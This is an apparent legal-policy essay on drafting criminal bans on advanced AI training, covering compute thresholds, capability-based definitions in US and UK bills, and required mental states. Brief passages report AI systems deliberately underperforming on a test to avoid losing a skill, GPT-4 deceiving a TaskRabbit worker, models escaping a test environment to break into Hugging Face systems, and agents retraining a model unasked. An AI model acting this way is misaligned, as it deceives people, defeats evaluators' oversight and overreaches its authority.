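Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight treaty proposals they studied set a numerical compute threshold, and that the level at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The table gives the main thresholds and how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach them at 40 percent utilization.

| FLOP | Who uses the line, and for what | Time for 1,000 H100s |
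|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on post-training; EU guidelines: a sign that a model is "general-purpose" | 3 days |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on training | 29 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: presumption of "systemic risk"; Sanders bill: temporary pause | 9 months |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: regulatory duties | 8 years |
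| 10^27 | Two treaty proposals: ban on training | 79 years |

The 10^26 thresholds determine which developers must publish documents or undergo evaluation, so a badly chosen number wastes money or misses a company. MIRI's thresholds would prohibit work that was already common. Its researchers counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the number above 10^25 at about 30. The researchers deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable.

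Regulators can quickly change their minds about what a compute threshold should be. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22 floating-point operations as the sign of a general-purpose model, then settled on 10^23 within months. If that threshold had defined a crime, training a model with an amount of compute between the two figures would have stopped being an offense.

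The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although neither side could predict or measure yields exactly. They therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A criminal court cannot be that lenient, but a legislature can write some tolerance into a compute threshold.

### Numbers in existing crimes

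Drug laws show that a quantity can be an element. In US federal law, dealing in 500 grams of a cocaine mixture brings a minimum sentence of five years, and five kilograms brings ten. Since *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the minimum.

The rule for what counts toward a threshold can matter more than the threshold itself. In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the defendants had sold 1,000 doses of LSD on blotter paper. The drug alone weighed about 50 milligrams, but with the paper it weighed 5.7 grams, and one gram was enough for a five-year minimum sentence. The Supreme Court included the paper because Congress had written "mixture or substance". A legislature may therefore choose a crude measure, even one that treats similar offenders differently, as long as the wording is clear. The Commission's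 exclusion of parent models would probably be upheld in a criminal statute for the same reason, even where it produces odd results.

Drunk-driving laws are a better model for uncertain measurements. In England and Wales, the limit has long been 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, and the prosecution does not have to show that the driver was impaired. The police take two breath samples and use the lower reading. Traditionally they have not charged drivers with readings below 40 micrograms, which allows for error in the machine. A training offense could copy both safeguards. The court could use the lower of the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of computing, and prosecutors could bring charges only when that estimate was at least 50 percent over the limit.

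A laboratory can weigh cocaine again, and a driver can have part of a blood sample tested independently, but a finished training run leaves only records and a model from which to work out how much computing it used. A defendant who kept good records could check the prosecution's arithmetic. If the defendant destroyed them, prosecutors would face a wider range of possible totals. The drafter must decide separately whether the offense requires the accused to have known the total.

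### Who may move the line, and how fast

The main precedent for letting a US agency set the threshold is the Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991). Chemists had been slightly altering banned drugs to make new ones that were still legal, and the government could not list them fast enough. Congress therefore let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to public safety". Prosecutors charged Daniel and Lyrissa Touby with making a stimulant called Euphoria, which the Drug Enforcement Administration had banned under this power. The Toubys argued that Congress could not delegate the power to define a crime in this way.

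The Court disagreed. Congress may delegate if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court did not decide whether crimes require more specific guidance than other rules, because this statute was specific enough either way. The statute required the Attorney General to consider the drug's history of abuse and its risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice. The Court also pointed out that a defendant could challenge the temporary ban at trial.

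Congress could follow the same pattern for AI by setting the limit at 10^25 and letting a department lower it for a year if smaller runs posed an imminent danger. The department would first have to consider listed factors and publish a notice. Defendants still ask the Court for a stricter test when a regulation defines a crime, so drafters would be wise to give the department more guidance than *Touby* requires.

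The existing proposals differ widely in how quickly they would allow compute limits to change. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve it, according to CongressDocket. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both agreed to keep it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decision to a 15-member council, which would vote by majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours.

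An emergency change of this kind would be hard to enforce through American criminal law. If Congress required 30 days' notice, as it did for drugs, the change could expire on the day it became enforceable. Without notice, an engineer's work could become a crime overnight because of a decision made abroad. A country could instead use the emergency change to suspend licenses, and apply criminal penalties only after publishing the new threshold at home.

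Giving officials the power to act quickly also does not mean that they will use it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by itself (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

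Whoever changes the compute limit can criminalize only later conduct. The US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws, and so does Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK. Suppose Larkfield finishes training a model in June with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, when the limit is 10^25, and the government lowers the limit to 5 × 10^24 in July. Larkfield committed no crime by finishing that run. If it resumes training in August, a prosecutor could argue that the new training is the crime and the earlier total is only a circumstance. American courts have accepted similar reasoning for laws that ban people with old convictions from having guns, because the crime is the later possession. A careful drafter would state whether computing done before the change counts toward the new limit and, if possessing the weights is also an offense, allow time to surrender or delete them.

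### Is training compute still a good proxy?

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for danger because, for years, the models trained with the most compute were also the most capable. That link is weakening, so a criminal law that relies on it could punish harmless work and fail to cover work that is dangerous.

One reason is progress in algorithms. Better designs and training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports a compute limit, concedes that they would "soon render any fixed threshold outdated". Distillation can take even less computing. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 problems with solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 operations assuming 40 percent utilization, which is a thousandth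 of the level at which MIRI's draft would begin monitoring. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading system a few months earlier, on competition mathematics. Training the base model had taken far more computing, but if a rule counted that too, the fine-tuning would barely increase the total despite the improvement in ability.

The same researchers then raised the model's score on one mathematics competition from 50 to 57 percent without any more training, by making it think for longer. This used more inference-time computing, the work a trained model does when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference. A person could run thousands of copies of a lawfully trained model on a dangerous project without committing a training offense.

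Developers' budgets keep growing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary commercial models, while efficient methods let capable ones stay below it. Raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, helps with the first problem but worsens the second. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would keep the threshold useful for longer, but they would make the ban much broader.

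Defenders of compute limits mostly accept that the measure is crude, but they answer that a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before starting it, whereas nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities. The MIRI researchers say they would prefer to limit capabilities and call computing "an available proxy". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says more generally that most risks vary continuously, so any usable threshold is a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure. Alcohol limits for drivers are similarly imprecise, since a driver just under the limit may be more dangerous than one just over it, but drivers can know the limit before they drive.

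This answers the complaint about fair notice well, but the complaint about justice only partly. Under the EU's rules, crossing 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. Someone charged with exceeding a fixed limit could prove that the model was harmless and still be guilty. That is easier to defend when the crime is bypassing a license the developer could have applied for and the sentence is modest than when exceeding the limit can by itself lead to 20 years in prison.

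## Can the crime be defined by what a system can do?

Training compute only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, so a legislature might prefer to ban dangerous abilities directly. Such a ban could cover a small but dangerous model and exempt a large, harmless one. The Sanders and Sobel bills both take this approach. However, abilities are harder to define than an amount of compute, and a developer may not know what a model can do until it exists.

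### The American definitions

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence, one of which compares the system with people. Sanders and Casar's early summary described AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text seems to set a higher bar, since Stan describes it as covering a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks.

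That difference could decide a case. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could present Brockman's remark to a jury as close to an admission. Under the introduced wording, equaling people would not be enough. Both versions leave it unclear whether "human" means an average adult or a leading specialist, and a model could easily outperform the average adult but not the specialist.

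The other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so jurors would have to infer it from abilities such as hacking and persuasion. Experts disagree about how much an AI system could do with those abilities.

Prosecutors would probably rely on the bill's precursor capabilities, which are easier to test. According to Del Schlangen's article in Reason, the bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, any one of which is enough. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and giving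 "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The phrase "could lead to" has no obvious lower limit. A longer memory or a cheaper way to train could lead to superintelligence. If the six traits are a complete list, this vagueness matters little, because a prosecutor must still prove one of them. If they are only examples, someone could face 20 years in prison over an unlisted trait, with no warning that it was covered.

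### The British definitions

Without mentioning human intelligence, ControlAI's May draft for the UK defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Read literally, this might cover a swarm of armed drones that adapts to enemy tactics, if it could be used against British troops, however limited the drones were in other ways. The ban binds the Crown, so it might cover the Ministry of Defence's own drones too.

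The verbs also describe acts of very different difficulty. Neutralizing an army is extraordinarily hard, but ordinary fraudsters circumvent the police every day. The definition therefore depends mostly on the words "serious damage" to distinguish superintelligence from a good hacking tool.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to definitions based on catastrophic results, because the law has to act before the harm happens. The British draft partly avoids this problem because its definition is based on what a system can do rather than what it has done. However, it may be impossible to prove conclusively that a system can neutralize the state until it does so.

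The draft therefore also restricts "precursor skills". The government would have to list four of them in regulations:

- attacking computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- acquiring money and other resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as chemical weapons or armed robots

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", without meaningful human direction. A model that helps a chemist make a nerve agent would not have the skill if the chemist stayed in charge. The American term "uplift" covers this kind of help.

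Under the British draft, work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Having the skill is not itself an offense. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI, given the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase. A security firm that trains a model to break into clients' networks so that the firm can fix the weaknesses could therefore be facilitating superintelligence, and its good intentions would be no defense.

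A material improvement in the skill creates a presumption that the work carried a substantial risk of superintelligence, even if the developer did not intend the improvement. The draft does not specify whether a defendant can rebut this presumption, although it expressly allows contrary evidence on a related point.

### Do existing models already qualify?

Existing models almost certainly have at least one of the American precursor capabilities, and the clearest evidence is on hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

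The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A defense lawyer could therefore dispute how well the models would perform against a real company, but would struggle to deny that they can hack. Under the British draft, going from no successes to success in every completed run looks like a clear material improvement. If a substantial part of the training had happened in the UK, OpenAI's developers would have to answer the presumption of risk.

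The evidence on AI research is also strong, but the legal wording is harder to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Schlangen cites METR's early November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development.

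Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. Without one, though, the bill may be too broad. Engineers have used software to automate parts of AI research, such as choosing a model's settings, for more than a decade. If automating one part is enough, the bill bans tools that nobody considers dangerous. If a system must automate the whole process, today's models may not qualify.

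Deception is easier to show. In tests before its 2023 release, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A chatbot that bluffs well at poker also deceives humans. This trait therefore covers almost every modern chatbot, unless the full text limits it to serious or unprompted deception.

The sponsors would probably answer that they mean to cover current models. They have said those models can hack and automate AI research, and Sanders wants to "hit the brakes", as Stan reports. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. These positions are consistent only if useful medical systems have none of the six traits. That may be true of a program that only reads X-rays, but a general model that can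 help design a drug can probably also write AI code.

If the sponsors' answer is right, the main complaint against the bill is that it is too broad rather than too vague, because the leading laboratories would know that the law applied to them. Only those with weaker systems, such as a firm running a two-year-old coding assistant, would be unsure whether it applied to them.

The British definition of superintelligence probably does not cover today's models. Pinsent Masons quotes Sobel as telling the House of Commons that superintelligence "would be a force so uncontrollable" that it would endanger national security, which suggests he meant a future system. Still, a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 might be able to circumvent the police in the ordinary sense of the words, and a prosecutor does not have to adopt the sponsor's interpretation.

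### Abilities that appear after training

Engineers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as training is scaled up, but they cannot use this to predict when the model will be able to hack a company.

Even after training ends, a model's measured ability depends on the instructions it gets, the software tools connected to it and the time it has to work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques for getting more out of trained models. Most improved test results by at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Some techniques leave the weights unchanged, so the same model file could fail a test and later pass it because someone had written better software around it.

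Suppose Ines Dahl tests Larkfield's finished model in July and finds no ability to hack. In September a customer connects it to standard security tools, and it breaks into a practice network. A crime of possessing a system that has displayed a banned ability would begin in September, whereas a crime of possessing a system with the capacity for it would begin when training produced the weights. Under the second definition, Dahl's July test would be evidence only of what she knew.

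The sponsors' summary mentions systems that someone could "easily" modify, which suggests the earlier date. That wording could also cover models whose dangerous abilities appear only after further training. The 26 minutes of fine-tuning in the s1 paper would probably count as easy, at least for someone who already had the paper's 1,000 worked solutions.

Models may also perform below their ability on a test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. A law requiring the removal of dangerous abilities would create the same situation in practice.

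A developer's own tests sometimes cannot establish whether a model has a given capability. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, in one of its models. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for a company to add safeguards, but a jury cannot convict on it.

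Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an in-house test of their hacking skills and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Discouraging testing for that reason would be a mistake, but a bare possession offense does discourage it, because thorough testing creates evidence against a developer who could otherwise claim she didn't know what her system could do.

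### How judges would assess the wording

In the American cases closest to "could lead to", judges had to imagine a risk. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) involved a 15-year minimum sentence for illegally possessing a gun after three earlier convictions for serious crimes. An earlier crime could count if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to picture the ordinary version of the crime rather than what the defendant had actually done, estimate how dangerous it was and decide whether that was dangerous enough. After several attempts to make this test workable, the Supreme Court struck the clause down in *Johnson*. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), it struck down a similar clause in immigration law, which the government had used to try to deport a man with two burglary convictions.

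A court deciding whether an ability "could lead to" superintelligence would face similar guesswork. It would have to imagine a series of future inventions ending in a machine nobody has built, and the statute sets no minimum probability. But the *Johnson* Court also said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Experts can test an actual model for hacking ability and tell a jury what they found. *Johnson* is therefore a serious argument against "could lead to" if that phrase alone can support a conviction, and perhaps against the definition based on disempowering humanity, but a much weaker one against the listed traits.

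Prosecutors would cite *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's rule requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A record shop that also sold pipes had challenged the rule as vague. The Court tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can be expected to study the rules before they act and can ask the authorities what a rule means. Frontier AI companies have large legal departments and could do both.

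The comparison has limits. The village could impose fines of only $10 to $500, and the Court said it is more tolerant of vague laws when the penalties are civil. It is also stricter when a law threatens free speech, and a developer charged with publishing model weights might argue that the law does so. Individual defendants, such as junior engineers, do not have their own legal departments, even if their employers do.

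*McFadden v. United States* (2015) comes closer to the scientific problem. Chemists used to evade drug laws by altering a molecule slightly, so in 1986 Congress extended the ban to new drugs with a structure "substantially similar" to a banned drug's, if their effects were also similar or the seller claimed they were. Stephen McFadden, who sold stimulants as "bath salts", argued that the law was too vague unless the prosecution had to prove that he knew about the similarity. The Court held that the prosecution must show either that he knew federal drug law controlled the substance or that he knew the features that brought it under the ban, and added that this requirement reduces any vagueness.

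A capability crime could use the same approach and require proof that the developer knew of the test results that brought her model under the ban. This would help Dahl in July, before anyone had found the hacking ability, but she still would not know what "automate" means.

The leading European case is *Cantoni v. France* (1996). A French court had convicted a supermarket manager of selling medicines that only pharmacists could sell, including vitamin C. The law defined a medicine partly by its effects, and lower courts had disagreed about similar products. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 7 of the Convention. It accepted that a law may have gray areas if it is clear in the large majority of cases. It also expected people in business to take special care and to get legal advice if necessary.

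*Cantoni* supports the British bill, but less than it first appears to. The manager could look up earlier decisions by France's highest court on what counted as a medicine. The first person charged with developing superintelligence would have no decisions to look up, and without earlier cases there could be no large majority of clear ones. In any case, British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They would have to interpret the definition compatibly with the Convention as far as possible, which would probably mean reading it narrowly.

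### Repairing the definitions

One fix is to replace the general descriptions with a closed list of tests. The British draft partly does this, since its regulations could set evaluation methods and thresholds as evidence of a material improvement, though not as conclusive evidence. If a score were conclusive, developers would know where the legal limit was. The regulator could publish the skill, the scoring method and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do. It would also have to specify which tools the model gets and for how long, because otherwise two laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite results.

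*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* favors crisp thresholds of this kind and compares them to nuclear treaties, which ban concrete steps towards a weapon. It also warns that companies can satisfy the letter of a fuzzy rule while defeating its purpose. A precise test has that weakness too, since a developer can train a model to fail it. Inspectors also can't weigh an ability as they can uranium. Tests become outdated quickly as well. A model first beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended practice network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten the institute's hardest network. A legislature would have to let the regulator change the list often, with notice each time.

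Another option is to let developers seek approval before training. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, allows a company to describe a planned deal to the Justice Department and receive an opinion within 30 days. A favorable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. The Sanders bill could be extended to do something similar, because it would already require companies to submit plans to the new department before developing advanced AI, according to Roll Call. An official could approve a training plan that covers when to pause, which tests to run and what to do with a bad result, though she could not promise that the model will be harmless, since nobody would know that yet. A developer who followed the plan would be safe from prosecution for whatever the training produced.

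A legislature could also make it a crime to carry on after finding a banned ability, rather than to create one. A developer who found one would have to stop training, secure the weights and tell the regulator within a fixed time. LawAI reports that OpenAI informed the European AI Office, the EU's regulator for the most advanced models, after the Hugging Face incident. This design solves the problem of Dahl's July test, because her duty would begin in September, when the ability was found.

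American online platforms must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. A similar reporting duty for AI would reward developers who didn't test their systems, so the law would have to require testing as well. It would also have to protect people who report promptly, because American engineers, unlike their companies, have a constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. They might use it if reporting what they had built meant admitting a crime.

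Banning only one ability would make these problems more manageable. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. "Self-improving" still needs a definition, since a model that corrects a bug in its own training code improves itself in a small way. The British offense of automating AI research, one of the draft's "accelerants", avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on the work people set up. An engineer may not know whether her model *can* do research on its own, but she usually knows whether she has told it to and whether anyone approves each stage. However, the offense is very broad and even covers using AI to design AI chips, if the AI has enough autonomy.

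The most practical design may use a compute threshold to decide whose systems must be tested, and the test results to decide what happens next. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has roughly this structure. It sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and separately defines superintelligence, in a definition that CongressDocket summarizes as including long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. A broader proposal described by the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a similar program, in which the Energy Department would evaluate advanced systems and developers could not deploy them until they met the program's requirements. By contrast, the Sanders bill would outlaw a small model with a listed trait even if no regulator had a reason to examine it.

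For a training crime, the tests would have to come before deployment. A developer planning to exceed 10^25 FLOP might have to stop for an official test at that limit and again each time the total doubled. Training past one of these points without a test, or continuing after failing one, would be an offense. The prosecution would have to prove how much compute the developer had used and that a test was missed or failed, but not that the model could overthrow a government. A developer who disputed a result could appeal to the regulator before anyone faced a charge.

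This would miss capable models trained below the limit, which better methods and distillation are making more common. The duty to stop and report could apply to capable models of any size, but only once somebody noticed what they could do.

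## What must the accused have known or intended?

Whether a law counts computing operations or tests for abilities, some people will break it without realizing it. A legislature has to decide which mistakes should excuse them. Someone accused of unlicensed training might not have realized that she was training a model, that the run exceeded the limit (or the system had a banned ability), or that the law required a license.

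In *United States v. Freed* (1971), Justice William Brennan considered separately each element of a similar crime, possessing unregistered hand grenades. In his view, the defendants had to know that they possessed the objects and that the objects were grenades, but not that the grenades were unregistered. A drafter could treat AI training the same way, by requiring proof that the accused knew about the training and its scale, but not that they knew about the licensing rule.

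Few people train a model without knowing it, but it can happen. A hacker might take over a university's computers and train a model on them. AI agents told to make a product faster might retrain its model overnight without being asked to, and their user might find out only in the morning. Requiring proof that the accused knew about the training would protect the university and the agents' user, and would rarely make a prosecution harder.

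### Who would be guilty?

Most disputes would be about the limit and the license. Suppose it is a crime to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a license, and that computing done by an earlier developer counts toward the total. Five people go over the limit:

- Dahl added up both stages of Larkfield's project in advance. She later deleted the logs.
- Larkfield's chief executive read a memo warning that the project might exceed the legal limit, and told her to carry on without asking for figures.
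- An engineer on the fine-tuning team knew the total, but a company lawyer had told him that the two stages counted separately.
- A graduate student downloaded a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned it for six days on 1,000 H100s. She had never looked up how much computing went into the original.
- An insurance firm paid to fine-tune a licensed developer's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model on its own claim letters, through the developer's website.

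In the table's first three columns, the mental state applies only to the size of the run. Willfulness means the person knew the facts and knew that the conduct was unlawful.

| | Strict liability | Recklessness | Knowledge | Willfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty, since deleting the logs suggests she knew the run was illegal |
| Chief executive | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if he thought an excess highly probable | Same as for knowledge, since the memo mentioned the legal limit |
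| Fine-tuning engineer | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty, if the jury believes him |
| Graduate student | Guilty | Guilty only if she saw a real risk | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Insurance firm | Guilty, if ordering the fine-tuning counts as training | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Suppose an engineer knows every relevant fact but wrongly believes his conduct is legal because a company lawyer told him so. Only a willfulness standard would help him, because it requires proof that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The usual defense of relying on an official statement would fail because a company lawyer is not an official.

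A mental element protects the insurance firm only if its employees happen not to know the model's size. Anyone who fine-tunes a model that is already over the limit breaks this law as soon as they adjust its weights, so an employee who had read about the model's size in the news would have guilty knowledge. Changing the definition of the conduct would be better. The European Commission's guidelines, for instance, generally treat a business that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

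### Acid, grenades and rifles

American judges normally presume that Congress intended crimes to require a guilty mind, but they relax this presumption for dangerous goods in regulated trades. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped sulfuric acid and another acid without describing them as corrosive liquids in the shipping papers, in violation of a regulation. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" such a regulation. The Supreme Court held that the company had to know what it was shipping, but did not have to know about the regulation. It reasoned that with dangerous products "the probability of regulation is so great" that anyone who handles them must be presumed to know the rules. A shipper who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would not be guilty. The Court suggested that it might decide differently about ordinary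 products such as pencils, dental floss or paper clips.

*Freed* rests on the same reasoning, since nobody should be surprised to learn that owning hand grenades is not innocent.

The Court has required a more culpable mental state when the conduct could easily be innocent. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took old practice-bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider that belief. It accepted strict liability for regulatory offenses when the penalties were small and a conviction did little harm to a person's reputation, but not for theft.

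In *Staples v. United States* (1994), Harold Staples was charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun. Someone had modified his rifle so that it could fire automatically, but he said it had never done so for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could. The Court reasoned that many Americans lawfully own rifles, and that the ten-year maximum sentence made it unlikely that Congress wanted to imprison people who did not know their rifles could fire automatically.

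In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Court extended this approach to a person's legal status. Hamid Rehaif lost the right to stay in the country after his university dismissed him for poor grades. He then went to a shooting range, although the law bans people who are in the US unlawfully from having guns. The prosecution had to prove he knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the US unlawfully. A mistake about immigration law could therefore excuse him.

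*Ruan v. United States* (2022) comes closest to a licensing offense. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally distribute certain drugs "except as authorized". Two doctors convicted over opioid prescriptions said they had believed the prescriptions were proper. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence that he was authorized, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was acting without authorization, or intended to. It reasoned that lack of authorization is what makes an otherwise useful act wrongful. It also pointed to the severe penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders bill.

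The same training run can be legal or illegal depending on a license, so a judge might follow *Ruan* if Congress banned "knowingly" training a large model "without authorization". But a defendant could be mistaken about whether it has a license or about whether it needs one. Larkfield knows that it has no license and could deny only that it knew it needed one. A junior engineer might know that a license is required but believe her company has one because her manager falsely told her so. She deserves a defense more than Larkfield does. The statute could require at least recklessness about whether the developer had a license, and state that ignorance of the licensing rule is no excuse.

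A legislature could also require willfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), Sillasse Bryan had people in Ohio buy pistols for him, promised to file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners without a dealer's license. He argued that the government hadn't proved he knew about the licensing law. The Court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal, and that his precautions helped to prove it.

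The Supreme Court has read "willfully" to require knowledge of the specific rule in a few highly technical laws that could punish people for conduct that seems innocent. These include tax laws and, in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a ban on splitting up cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. A compute limit with pages of counting rules looks technical too, so a defense lawyer would argue that "willfully" requires the same knowledge there. If Congress uses the word, it should define it.

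### A frontier laboratory and a graduate student

Whether training a model is more like shipping acid or owning a rifle depends mostly on the size of the run. At 40 percent utilization and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on H100s. Anyone spending that much on AI can afford a lawyer and should expect some regulation. But 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require approval, costs about $14,000, which a research group could spend on an ordinary experiment.

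The reasoning of *International Minerals* therefore fits a frontier laboratory well. Its managers can fairly be expected to know the licensing law, but a conviction should still require that they knew the run was over the limit or saw a real risk that it was. Prosecutors could usually prove this from the laboratory's own plans, because a laboratory renting 10,000 chips would normally work out how long it will need them.

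*Staples* and *Rehaif* fit the graduate student better. *Lambert v. California* helps her less, because it protects people who fail to perform a duty they had no reason to suspect, whereas she acted by starting a training run. Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in his dissent that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law", and courts have rarely applied it, so she should not have to rely on it. If a legislature wants a low limit, it could require willfulness for small runs and rule out ignorance of the license requirement as an excuse only above 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could also write to large buyers of chips to explain the law, making it much harder for them to plead ignorance.

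English law has a similar divide. Judges presume that Parliament intends an offense to require a guilty mind, but they are readier to accept strict liability where public safety is at stake. In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), part of a building collapsed after builders departed from the approved plans. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Hong Kong, held that the prosecution did not have to prove the builders knew the departure was "material". Although the maximum sentence was three years in prison, the court accepted strict liability on this point because it would encourage builders to be careful. A British court might accept a similar rule for a licensed AI company that knew its training run was large but did not know it was larger than allowed. The rule would be much harder to justify if the offense carried a life sentence.

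### The 2025 executive order

US federal policy also discourages strict liability. In an executive order of May 9, 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, President Trump described strict-liability offenses as "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil rather than criminal enforcement for them. Under the order, any new regulation with criminal penalties should state the mental element for each part of the offense, and agencies must send proposed strict-liability crimes to the White House's regulatory review office.

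The order still appears to be in force. In April, the Department of Justice carried out one of the order's instructions by publishing *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), which lists 62 offenses in regulations, with the mental element and penalties for each. The OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, announced its own list in May. A later president could easily cancel the policy, though. According to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025), Trump issued a similar order in the last days of his first term, and President Biden revoked it in May 2021.

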